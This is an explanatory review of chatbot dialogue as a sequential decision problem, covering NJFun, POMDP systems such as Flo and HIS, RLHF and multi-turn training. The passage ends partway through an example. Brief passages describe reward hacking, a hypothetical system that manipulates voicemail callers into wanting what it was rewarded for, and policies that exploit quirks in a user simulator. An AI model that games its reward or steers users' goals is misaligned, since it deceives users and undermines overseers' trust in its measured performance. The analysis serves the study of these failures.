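# Chatbot dialogue as a sequential decision problem: reward from user feedback and its limits

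## What does it mean to treat a conversation as a series of decisions?

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Each reply is a choice among many, and it affects what the user says next. Researchers therefore often describe a chatbot as an agent with a sequential decision problem. The agent acts, its environment (here, the user) reacts, and the goal is a good outcome from the whole series of actions. Reinforcement learning is the field that studies such problems. In it, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

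The rules of chess determine who wins, so they also define the reward. Conversation has no such rule, so developers must choose a proxy for success. The most convenient is the user's own reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint, a rephrased question, or a return visit the next day. These signals are easy to collect but imperfect, since people can be pleased with a reply that did them no good and annoyed by one that helped.

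The view of dialogue as a decision problem is older than today's language models. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert introduced it at AT&T Bell Labs in *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies* (1998), where they showed that designing a dialogue strategy can be stated as an optimisation problem. In a fuller paper, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), they claimed that any dialogue system can be described as a sequential decision process and, with a few extra assumptions, as a Markov decision process.

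In a Markov decision process (MDP), the state *s* is the information the system has when it chooses, and an action *a* is something it can do in that state. After the action, the world moves to a new state *s′* with transition probability *P(s′|s,a)*, and the system receives a reward, which may be zero most of the time. A policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action if the choice is partly random.

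The return is the sum of the rewards over a conversation. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by *γ^t*, where the discount factor *γ* is a number from 0 to 1. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. With *γ* = 1 it adds the full 1, and with *γ* = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain anything from earlier in the conversation that still matters.

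### NJFun, a telephone guide to New Jersey

In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, first published in 2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues applied this scheme to NJFun, a working telephone system that told human callers about things to do in New Jersey. Its database indexed wineries, museums, zoos, theatres and similar places by type of activity, location and time of day. NJFun tried to get these three values from the caller in turn, asking for each at most twice. It then searched the database, using a wildcard for any value it had failed to obtain.

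NJFun's speech recogniser could mishear callers. When one caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope, the system responded with a question about going to a zoo. Much of the design of such a system therefore concerned how to handle mishearing, and the researchers let the system learn how to make two kinds of choice.

One choice in NJFun was how tightly to steer the caller. The system could open with "How may I help you?", which lets people say everything at once but makes their speech harder to recognise, or it could tell them to name an activity from a list. It could also vary the recogniser's grammar, the set of phrases it would accept. With a directive prompt and a permissive grammar, the caller heard a request for one item but could volunteer others. The other choice was whether to confirm what the system had heard. Having heard "Lambertville", it could check the name with the caller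 or carry on. Confirming catches errors but lengthens the call, though some callers like the reassurance. Designers of the time disagreed about both choices, so the researchers wanted data to settle them.

What should the state be? The full record of the call, audio included, is the obvious answer, and Singh and colleagues rejected it as impractical. They planned to estimate transition probabilities by counting, and a few hundred calls would never have produced the same full record twice. So they compressed each moment of a call into seven features:

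- whether the system had greeted the caller;
- which of the three values it was working on;
- how confident the recogniser was, or whether the caller had confirmed or denied the value;
- whether it had a value at all;
- how often it had asked;
- which grammar it had used;
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call.

For instance, the code 1 2 2 1 0 0 1 means that NJFun has greeted the caller and is working on the location. In this state, it already has a value for the location, obtained with high confidence through the permissive grammar without having to ask, and the call has gone well so far. Only 62 such states can occur. The compression discards information that might have helped, such as the recogniser's average confidence over the whole call, but the researchers accepted that loss to get enough examples of each state.

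NJFun's designers allowed two actions in 42 of the states. In the others, they fixed the sensible action by hand so that the system could not, for example, open with "goodbye". Two options in each of 42 states make 2^42 possible policies, about 4.4 trillion. The usual practice was to have an expert design a handful of complete versions and compare them on real users, which could have covered only a tiny fraction of these policies.

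A system has to try actions to learn about them. The training version of NJFun picked actions at random, with equal probability, whenever it had a choice. In training, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project called the system, each with six set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville in the morning. They produced 311 complete dialogues, of which 155 began with the directive greeting and 156 with the open one. The researchers had worded every prompt so that any random sequence still made sense to a caller.

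The reward came only at the end of a call. It was +1 if NJFun had searched with exactly the activity, place and time in the task description, and −1 otherwise. Since the researchers had written the tasks, they could compute the reward from the logs without asking for anyone's opinion.

From the logs they then built the MDP. Their estimate of *P(s′|s,a)* is a simple fraction: the number of times the system took action *a* in state *s* and landed in *s′*, divided by the number of times it took *a* in *s*. The expected reward *R(s,a)* comes from the same records. With both in hand, one can work out the value of each action in each state, known as its Q-value:

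$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V(s')\, P(s'|s,a)$$

Here *V(s′)*, the value of the next state, is the highest Q-value of any action available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value, discounted by *γ*, of the states it may lead to, assuming the system chooses as well as it can from then on. As an example with invented numbers, suppose NJFun has recognized a town name with low confidence. If it confirms the name, the call moves with probability 0.8 to a state worth 0.5 and with probability 0.2 to a state worth 0, so confirming is worth 0.4. If continuing without confirming leads to a state worth 0.1, the system should confirm.

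The equation defines each Q-value in terms of others, and value iteration is the standard way to solve it. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly recomputes them all from the right-hand side until none changes by more than a small threshold. These repeated updates carry information about the final reward back from the last choice in a call to the first. Singh and colleagues found that reasonable values of *γ* made no difference to the policy and used *γ* = 1. With *γ* = 1 and no reward before the end, a Q-value is the expected final score, which is twice the probability of completing the task, minus one.

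The resulting policy opened with "How may I help you?" and became more directive when it had to ask again. It fell back on the strict version when asking again for the activity, and mostly on the mixed version for the location. It asked users to confirm a value mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the threshold varied with which of the three values it was confirming, the grammar, and how the call had gone. The researchers write that they would not have predicted this pattern of falling back.

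### What the test showed

A new group of 21 callers then did the same six tasks with the learned policy, in 124 complete dialogues. Exact completion rose from 52% to 64%. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time (*p* = 0.059), just above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Measure | Range | Training | Test | *p* |
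|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of the search terms | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Callers' rating (bad, so-so, good) | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Would use NJFun regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Two related measures, both computed from the logs, improved significantly, but the callers' own ratings did not. The average rating went from 0.18 to 0.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and answers to the other survey questions hardly changed. Callers gave fewer very good and fewer very bad ratings, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for that.

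The ratings support only limited conclusions. The researchers had trained the system to complete tasks and had no reason to expect that people would like it better. A non-significant change in a sample of 21 people also doesn't establish that opinion stayed the same. The result does show that task success and user ratings do not always improve together, so a developer who uses one as the reward cannot assume that the other will improve too.

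Task completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks, when callers already knew the system. It fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, although that drop was not statistically significant. A policy that maximises the average reward over all calls can improve results for experienced users while making them worse for newcomers, and Singh and colleagues say that a system with mostly new callers might need retraining.

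To check how well the MDP modelled the callers, the researchers took 1,000 randomly generated policies and compared the value it predicted for each with the average reward in the training calls that happened to follow that policy. The correlation was a modest 0.31, but it rose to 0.5 among policies with more than ten such calls. For the learned policy, the MDP predicted an average reward of 0.534, equivalent to about 77% completion, while the real test gave 64%. Some gap is expected, because a search through trillions of policies tends to favour one that happened to do well in the training data. The researchers also estimated how five standard hand-designed policies would have done. The learned policy did better than all of them, though not significantly better than the best, which always asked open questions and always confirmed. That comparison favours the learned policy because it uses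 the same calls that the policy was learned from.

Singh and colleagues also concede that their seven features only approximate the true state. The features don't include what the caller actually wants, and a problem whose state is partly hidden needs a richer model.

### From 62 states to a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It takes the whole transcript as input and applies what it learned from similar texts, so nobody has to count how often each exact history has occurred. The need for those counts forced the NJFun team to compress the transcript into a smaller state, but the full transcript is now the usual choice of state.

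Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, define the state at turn *t* as the dialogue history so far, *s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, …, x_t)*, where each *x* is a message from the user and each *a* a reply from the system. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability for every possible reply to that history. The transition is the user's next message, drawn from a distribution that the developer does not know. In their working cycle, they deploy the current policy, log a batch of real conversations, retrain on them and deploy again, repeating a process that the NJFun team went through once.

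A system from the delivery company Meituan is even closer to NJFun. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model for calls that recruit restaurants and couriers into paid campaigns and bonus schemes. The state is again the dialogue history, there is no discounting, and the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end. However, the Meituan agent earns its +1 when the person on the line accepts the company's offer, whereas NJFun earned it when callers got the information they were looking for. Both fit the definition of an MDP, which does not require the reward to represent the user's interest.

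The definition of an action is less settled than the definition of a state. One option is to treat each token as an action. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that transitions within a reply are then trivial, because the next state is the old text plus one token. The transition is unpredictable only when the reply ends and a block of new text arrives from the user or a software tool.

One can also treat the complete reply as the action. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a task with only one reply then becomes a contextual bandit, a problem with a single choice, a single reward and no future to plan for, while a task with several replies remains a true MDP. Treating whole replies as actions makes the set of possible actions enormous, since every string of text is one.

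*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. Its upper-level MDP has one step per reply, and each of those steps contains a lower-level MDP with one step per token. The upper level learns how good a reply is for the rest of the conversation, and the lower level learns to write replies that score well by that standard. *ATPO* (2026) uses the same nesting for medical consultations.

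Finally, an action can be a strategy, such as offering reassurance or making a counter-offer. NJFun's actions were strategies, each with one fixed wording. A language model can phrase the same strategy in many ways, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* that a strategy's label alone doesn't distinguish a good phrasing from a clumsy one. They define an action as a strategy *k* paired with an utterance *u* that carries it out. The system picks *k* based on what it has observed, then picks *u* based on those observations and *k*, so the probability of the pair is the probability of picking *k* times the probability of then picking *u*.

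### Tokens, turns, conversations, months

These choices matter because they determine how many decisions a reward has to be spread across. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations that users had made public, chatbot replies average about 1,115 tokens. Three replies of that length amount to three decisions if each turn counts as one, and more than 3,300 if each token does. If a thumbs-up comes at the end, a token-level method has to work out which of those thousands of decisions contributed to it. Zhou and colleagues report that one such method needed more than ten days on a task in their experiments.

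The effect of discounting also depends on whether each step is a turn or a token. A factor of 0.99 per turn reduces a reward three turns away by only about 3%. The same factor per token, over a single reply of 1,115 tokens, shrinks a reward to about 0.00001 of its size. Training on single replies therefore tends to use no discounting.

Most conversations are short, and a few are very long. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyzes part of the ShareChat data and finds a median of three exchanges and a mean of 7.5 for ChatGPT. Google's Gemini also has a median of three, with a mean of 11.2, while the search assistant Perplexity has a median of one and a mean of 1.6. A conversation of one exchange has no later turn to plan for. The long conversations raise the means, and in them an early reply can help or harm what comes after.

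A person's use of a chatbot can extend far beyond one conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots, over hundreds of conversations within months. These users are not typical, but they show how much a single conversation can leave out. NJFun counted reward only until the caller hung up. If a developer likewise ends the return at the close of a conversation, training ignores a reply's later effects, such as feeding a bad habit or teaching a skill the user applies months later. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, says this is roughly the present situation: preference labels from single sessions are cheap and easy to optimise, while developers rarely measure outcomes over longer periods.

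### Where the reward comes from

The NJFun team could check success against a task sheet. Users of a public chatbot bring their own purposes and often do not state them, so its developer has no such sheet and relies on feedback from people instead.

Explicit feedback is a rating that someone gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star score, or the "good", "so-so" or "bad" that NJFun's callers said at the end of a call. Users rarely give it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that in a nine-week study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

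Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer interprets as a rating. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for it in the user's next message, which might rephrase the request, point out a mistake with or without correcting it, ask for something that was missing, or say "Great job!" Actions outside the text can also be implicit feedback, such as keeping an edit the system made or coming back the next day.

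Neither kind covers every reply that a model might produce in training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on people's judgements. It gives each reply a score that predicts how much people would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between replies to train the reward model, and then have the chatbot generate replies and adjust it towards those that score well. The judges are usually paid annotators. When the judgements come from the people who use the product, the method is called reinforcement learning from user feedback.

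In symbols, for a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, RLHF looks for the policy *π* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *r_φ* is the reward model. The second term is a penalty, weighted by *β*, that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model *π_ref*, usually the model from which training began. The objective has no transition from one state to the next. Lambert explains that in the standard version the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the reply has no influence on the next prompt, and one prompt with one reply is a whole episode. So although the method uses the vocabulary of sequential decisions, its most common form treats each reply as a separate decision.

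The reward model also only approximates what people want, and training optimises it heavily. This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not achieve what the reward was meant to stand for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective *r\**, which nobody observes, from the proxy that training maximises in its place. Hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that score highest on the proxy while *r\** gets worse. Even NJFun could have done this under a looser reward. If the researchers had given +1 whenever the right winery appeared somewhere in the results, a system free to skip its questions could have searched with three wildcards and read the caller the entire database.

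## How can a system act well when it cannot see what the user wants?

NJFun's state recorded how a call was going but not what the caller wanted. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes what the caller wants in the state. The system cannot observe this, so it keeps a probability for each thing the caller might want and uses those probabilities to choose its actions.

*Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) was probably the first paper to apply this model to spoken dialogue. It describes Florence Nightingale, or Flo, a prototype robot for nursing homes. People could ask Flo for the time, a medication schedule or the television listings, or send it to the kitchen or the bedroom. The state was the user's intention, such as wanting to know what was on NBC, whereas earlier systems had used their own progress through a task,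 such as booking a flight. Flo had 13 states and 20 actions, of which ten did something for the user and ten asked a question to clarify or confirm.

Flo's microphone sat on the robot, some way from the speaker, and picked up background noise. Telephone systems also had trouble recognising speech. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that in commercial systems at AT&T, the recogniser was right 92.1% of the time on yes/no questions, but only 77.6% when callers named a city and state. No cut-off on its confidence scores separated all the correct results from the errors. One mistake could derail a whole call. When a flight-booking system asked a caller's name, the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron", and the system then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece.

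### Keeping track of the possibilities

The system's probabilities over the hidden states make up its belief, *b*. After the system takes action *a* and receives an observation *o*, which in these systems is the output of the speech recogniser, it computes a new belief *b′*:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o|s',a) \sum_s P(s'|s,a)\, b(s)$$

To compute the sum on the right, the system multiplies the old probability of each state *s* by the chance of moving from there to *s′*, then adds the results. This gives the probability of *s′* before the new observation. The system then multiplies it by the factor in front, which is the chance of the observation if *s′* is the true state, so states that make the observation likely gain probability relative to the others. The sign ∝ means that the system then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1.

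If the model's probabilities are correct, a belief sums up everything in the dialogue history that is relevant to the hidden state. A POMDP policy can therefore map beliefs to actions without using the transcript.

Williams and Young (2007), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, split the hidden state into three parts: the user's goal *g*, what the user actually said last *u*, and a record of the conversation so far *h*. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review of the field, write the update for this version as

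$$b'(g',u',h') \propto P(o|u')\, P(u'|g',a) \sum_g P(g'|g,a) \sum_h P(h'|g',u',h,a)\, b(g,h)$$

Suppose a travel system has just asked where the caller is going, and the recogniser returns "Austin". Each factor then answers a separate question:

- *P(o|u′)*: how often does the recogniser return "Austin" when someone says "Boston"?
- *P(u′|g′,a)*: how likely is a caller who wants to go to Boston to answer this question with "Boston", and not with "tomorrow morning" or silence?
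- *P(g′|g,a)*: how likely is it that the caller's goal has changed since the last turn?
- *P(h′|g′,u′,h,a)*: how does the record change, for example from "destination not yet discussed" to "destination given"?

### Save or delete?

Williams and Young illustrate the method with a voicemail system. The caller has heard a message and wants to save or delete it. The system can save, delete, or ask. Before it asks, the probability that the caller wants to save is 0.65. The speech recogniser turns "save" into "delete" with probability 0.2 and "delete" into "save" with probability 0.3.

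The reward is +5 for the right action and −1 for each question. Deleting a message the caller wanted to keep has a reward of −20, because the caller may lose something important. Saving an unwanted message has a reward of −10, since the caller can still delete it later. The caller's goal stays the same throughout the exchange about a message, so the sum in the belief update equals the old belief.

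Suppose the system asks and the recogniser returns "delete". The probability of that result is 0.2 if the caller wants to save and 0.7 if the caller wants to delete. Multiplying by the old beliefs gives 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 for save and 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 for delete. Dividing 0.13 by the sum of the two, 0.375, gives a new probability of about 0.35 for save. A second "delete" would lower it to 0.13, while a "save" would raise it to 0.59.

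The expected reward of an action is its reward in each state, weighted by the belief. With a probability *p* of save, saving is worth 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and deleting is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. To value a question, one has to look ahead:

$$V(b) = \max_a \left[ r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o|b,a)\, V(b') \right]$$

This is NJFun's value equation with beliefs in place of states and a sum over the recogniser's possible outputs. The table applies it to a single message, with no discounting (*γ* = 1) and no limit on the number of questions.

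| Recogniser output so far | Probability of save | Save now | Delete now | Ask (again) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | −0.25 | −11.25 | 0.55 |
| "save" | 0.83 | 2.48 | −15.80 | 1.89 |
| "delete" | 0.35 | −4.80 | −3.67 | 0.01 |
| "delete", "save" | 0.59 | −1.21 | −9.65 | 0.23 |
| "delete", "delete" | 0.13 | −8.03 | 1.71 | 1.63 |

The system should start by asking whether the user wants to save or delete the message. It should save after one "save" but wait for a second "delete" before deleting, and even then asking a third time is almost as good as deleting. Under the best policy, the system saves once the probability that the user wants to save is above about 0.75. It deletes only once the probability that the user wants to delete is above about 0.86, because the penalty for a wrong deletion is twice the penalty for a wrong save.

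If the phone kept deleted messages in a recycle bin, the penalty for a wrong deletion might be only 5. With the same caller and recogniser, deleting after a single "delete" would then be worth 1.53, while asking again would be worth about 1.40, so the system should delete at once.

The first question also shows why the system has to plan ahead. If it could ask only once and then had to act, asking would be worth about −0.83, less than the −0.25 from saving immediately. Allowing a second question after a "delete" raises the value of asking to 0.30. Most of the benefit of asking comes from this follow-up, so a system that looked only one question ahead would save immediately instead.

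Roy and colleagues had set Flo's rewards on the same principle. A wrong answer about television is only irritating, but a robot that leaves the room at the wrong moment can do more harm, so they penalised mistaken movements heavily and questions lightly. In one exchange, the recogniser returned "that that hello be" from someone who wanted Flo to go to the bedroom, and the robot asked for confirmation. When the next result contained the word "bedroom", it went there. The researchers found that the policy asked too many verification questions, and suggested increasing the penalty for questions as a conversation goes on. They also found the policy extremely sensitive to parameters they had set by hand.

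### Too many states to solve

In the voicemail example, a belief is one number between 0 and 1, and solving the problem means finding two cut-off points in that range. With *n* states, a belief is a point in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions, and a solution has to assign an action to every region of that space. Roy and colleagues solved a reduced problem with seven states exactly in 729 seconds, but their program could not finish for Flo's full 13 states.

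They got round this by summarising a belief as the most likely state and the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A robot that is fairly sure you want the television listings and one that has hardly any idea may have the same best guess, but the second has the higher entropy and more reason to ask. On the seven-state problem this approximation took 0.7 seconds, though it earned less reward than the exact solution.

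Realistic systems have far more states than Flo. Williams describes a travel system that covers just three cities, and so six possible journeys. Multiplying these by nine possible histories, 18 things the caller might have said, and a yes-or-no marker for the first turn gives 1,944 states. In their 2013 review, Young and colleagues say that even a moderately sized system can have more than 10^10 states. With that many, even writing down the transition probabilities is impractical, let alone finding the best policy.

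The Hidden Information State (HIS) model makes the problem smaller partly by grouping user goals that the conversation has not yet distinguished. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues built the model into a system that recommended hotels, restaurants and bars in a fictitious town. Before the caller speaks, "a cheap Chinese restaurant in the east" and "a bar with live music" can share one probability.

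The HIS system starts with all goals in a single group, or partition, whose probability is 1. If the caller seems to ask for a bar, it splits the partition in two. A table of prior probabilities gives bars 0.4, so the new "bar" partition receives 0.4 and everything else keeps 0.6. The split only divides existing probability. The belief update then shifts probability towards the partitions that fit what the recogniser returned. If the caller later mentions food or an area, the system splits the relevant partitions again. It only has to list the combinations of venue, food, price and location that the conversation has made relevant. Even so, the number of partitions can grow exponentially with the length of a dialogue, so later versions had to merge the unlikely ones.

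The other reduction simplifies planning. Most sensible replies involve only the one or two most likely goals, so the system keeps its full belief but chooses actions in a much smaller "summary space", which contains those goals and a simplified description of the user's last act and the history. The policy picks a general action, such as confirming something, and a hand-written rule turns it into a specific one, such as asking whether the caller wants Russian food.

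Even the summary space is large. The HIS policy needed around 100,000 training dialogues, compared with 311 for NJFun. No team could recruit enough callers, so the researchers wrote a user simulator. It drew a random goal, kept an agenda of things to say, and sent them through a program that introduced recognition errors. The policy lost 1 point for each system turn and gained 20 points for recommending a venue that met all the simulated user's requirements.

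In a sample conversation with an error rate of about 15%, the system at first mistakes a request for a restaurant for a request for a hotel. After the caller repeats the request twice, the probabilities of restaurant and hotel become similar, and the system asks which one the caller wants. Evidence for Russian food accumulates over the next few turns, and the system recommends a suitable restaurant on its seventh turn. Nobody had programmed a special procedure for recovering from the mistake, but the recovery did require a patient caller.

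Thomson and Young (2010) kept the belief manageable in a different way. Their system, Bayesian Update of Dialogue State (BUDS), splits the goal into pieces such as the type of venue, the food and the area, and keeps a separate distribution for each piece. It covers every value but can represent only some of the connections between the pieces, whereas the HIS model can represent all the connections but only for the most likely combinations.

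### Trials with simulated and real users

In simulation, POMDP systems clearly beat systems that committed to one interpretation. Over 100 dialogues, Flo's approximate POMDP policy earned an average reward of 230.7 per dialogue, against 49.7 for an MDP policy. However, the simulated dialogues came from the same model the POMDP used for planning, so its assumptions about users and errors were guaranteed to be correct.

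In Williams's three-city ticket system, the POMDP's advantage came from tracking a belief over the caller's possible goals, whereas the MDP kept a single guess and replaced it with every new recognition result. The reward was +10 for the right ticket, -10 for the wrong one and -1 for each question. Both systems did worse as the simulated error rate rose, but the POMDP's lead grew. Thomson and Young found much the same with BUDS, using 5,000 simulated dialogues at each error level. At low error rates, a conventional hand-written system did just as well. At higher rates, BUDS did better even with a hand-written policy, which suggests that tracking the belief was useful in itself. A learned policy improved the results further.

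Roy and colleagues also ran what they call a preliminary test of Flo with three people. Each person used both versions and labelled the robot's actions correct, acceptable or wrong.

| User | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Time to fill a request, POMDP | Time to fill a request, MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

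Speech recognition was least accurate for the second user. With that user, the POMDP took longer than the MDP but made far fewer errors. Recognition was most accurate for the third user, and the two versions earned similar rewards. Three users are too few to establish much, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction, because tracking a belief about what the user wants doesn't help a system that is already certain of it.

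Larger tests followed. *The Hidden Information State Dialogue Manager* (Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2007) reports that the HIS tourist system completed over 90% of tasks in a user study. A live comparison in 2010 used a telephone service that gave bus information to people in Pittsburgh outside office hours. Unlike paid participants with set tasks, these callers wanted to catch actual buses. Two POMDP systems succeeded more often than the hand-written one when speech recognition was poor, but the hand-written system, which had been refined for years, did slightly better when recognition was good.

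The live test matters because a policy can earn a very high reward from the simulator that trained it and then perform poorly with real users. According to the 2013 review, POMDP optimisation is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a simulated user. Young and colleagues recommend training on one simulator and testing on another, which at least exposes policies that depend on the quirks of the first.

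### What the model takes for granted

A modern chatbot usually receives typed text, so it rarely has to infer which words the user produced, but it still has to work out what the user means by them. Someone who pastes in a cover letter and types "thoughts?" may want a check for typos, a frank verdict or some reassurance before sending it. In the belief update, *P(o|u′)* is now easy to model, and the hard term is *P(u′|g′,a)*, which links a person's goal to their words.

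The classical systems made that link manageable by starting from a fixed set of goals. The voicemail system had two, the travel system six, and the tourist system every combination that its description of the town allowed. A goal outside the set has probability zero, and evidence cannot raise it, because the update only multiplies and rescales probabilities. If a voicemail caller wants to forward the message to a colleague, the system will still divide all its probability between saving and deleting. Two answers misheard as "delete" would raise the probability of deleting to 87%, although the caller never wanted that. The HIS model allows for the possibility that the recogniser has missed what the caller said, but not for a goal that its designers left out.

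Nobody can list every goal a user might have in open-ended chat. Language models don't need such a list because they infer intent directly from text, but they then have no explicit belief about the user's goal that a developer could inspect or use to calculate the value of asking a question.

Even with a complete list, someone has to supply the probabilities. Doshi (2007), in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, objects that a POMDP needs many parameters, which are hard to specify and take a lot of resources to estimate. Williams, however, says that a few hundred dialogues or fewer are generally enough to fit the models. That is plausible for booking a flight, where most callers answer a given question in one of a few ways, but much less plausible for a system that people can ask about anything.

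The rewards are a harder problem. A designer can defend the voicemail penalties because everybody understands what losing a message means. The tourist system was trained with a simulated user that had a set goal, so the training program could check whether the recommended restaurant matched it. Young and colleagues write in their review that even success is difficult to establish with real callers. When asked whether they got everything they wanted, many people say yes to be polite, and others say no because they expected the impossible. Young and colleagues doubted that learning from real users would be truly effective until biometric technology could measure a user's emotional state. A reward based on that measurement would still reflect only how callers felt.

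In open-ended chat, the seriousness of a mistake also varies between requests, and the user may be the only one who knows how serious it would be. Misunderstanding a request for a limerick wastes a few seconds, but misunderstanding a question about a drug dose could injure someone. The right moment to stop asking questions depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a system that doesn't know this cannot calculate when to stop, however accurate its belief about the user's intent. In assistance games, a related kind of model, the user's reward is one of the hidden variables the system has to infer.

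Finally, most of these systems assumed that the user's goal stays fixed. The HIS model defines a dialogue as lasting exactly as long as it takes to satisfy one goal, so the system treats a change of mind as a recognition error. In the voicemail example, the belief that the caller wants to save is 0.59 whether "save" comes before or after "delete". That is correct if the caller's goal has stayed the same, but if the caller has just changed their mind, the last answer should count for much more than the first.

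The general POMDP doesn't require fixed goals. In Williams's version, the probability of a new goal can depend on what the system has just said. But rewarding the system for satisfying whatever goal the user ends up with gives it an incentive to change that goal. Suppose that asking "You'll want to keep that one, won't you?" made every voicemail caller want to save the message. The system could then save every message and earn 4 each time (5 for the right action minus 1 for the question), compared with 0.55 for the best policy that finds out what callers want without changing it. The first policy would count as better because the reward includes no penalty for changing what callers want.

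## How are language models trained for whole conversations and unstated goals?

Unlike the voicemail system, a language model has no list of possible goals from which to calculate a question's value. It can still learn from experience when a question is useful, but only if its training takes into account what happens after the question, which standard RLHF does not do.

### One reply or the whole conversation

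Let *s* be a dialogue history that ends with a message from the user, *a* a reply, and *r* the reward model's score. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the reference model, standard RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\left[\, r(s,a) \,\right]$$

where *D* is a fixed collection of histories. Training for the whole conversation maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi(\cdot|s_t),\; x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)}\left[\, R(x_1,a_1,\dots,x_T,a_T) \,\right]$$

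Here *P* is the distribution of the user's next message, and *R* scores the finished conversation of *T* exchanges. The one-reply objective is a contextual bandit problem because it does not include the user's next message, so nothing the user does after the reply can affect it.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with applying RLHF to dialogue. Developers commonly take recorded conversations, treat everything before the last reply as the prompt, and train the model only to write the last reply. Another model wrote the earlier replies, so training doesn't prepare the system to continue from its own replies, mistakes included, as it must in use. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

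An example with invented numbers shows how this affects clarifying questions. Someone asks for a program to "clean up" a text file, which has two equally likely meanings. The reward model gives a complete program 0.8 and a question about the meaning 0.3, so training on single replies favours the program. Training on whole conversations could instead give a score of 1 if the user ends up with the right program and 0 if not, minus 0.1 for each extra message the user has to write.

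- If the system asks, the user writes one more message, and the system then succeeds 95% of the time. Asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.
- If the system guesses, it is right half the time and earns 1. Otherwise the user has to correct it. If it recovers in 60% of those cases, a wrong guess is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and guessing is worth 0.75 on average.

Asking is better than guessing here, but guessing would be better if one meaning had a probability above 0.7 or if the system recovered easily from a wrong guess. With 95% success after a correction, guessing would be worth 0.925. The value of asking therefore depends on how well a model recovers from a wrong guess.

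Under the one-reply objective, an annotator could still give a question a high score by imagining the rest of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two ways of scoring single replies did not favor the question. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words with the programming library NLTK. One reply was a complete function that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked about the user's preferences. A language model grading helpfulness rated the function higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated the next two or three exchanges and scored the result, the question scored much higher than the function.

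### Do models recover from a wrong guess?

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested recovery by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asks how long Jay will need, then supplies the facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour.

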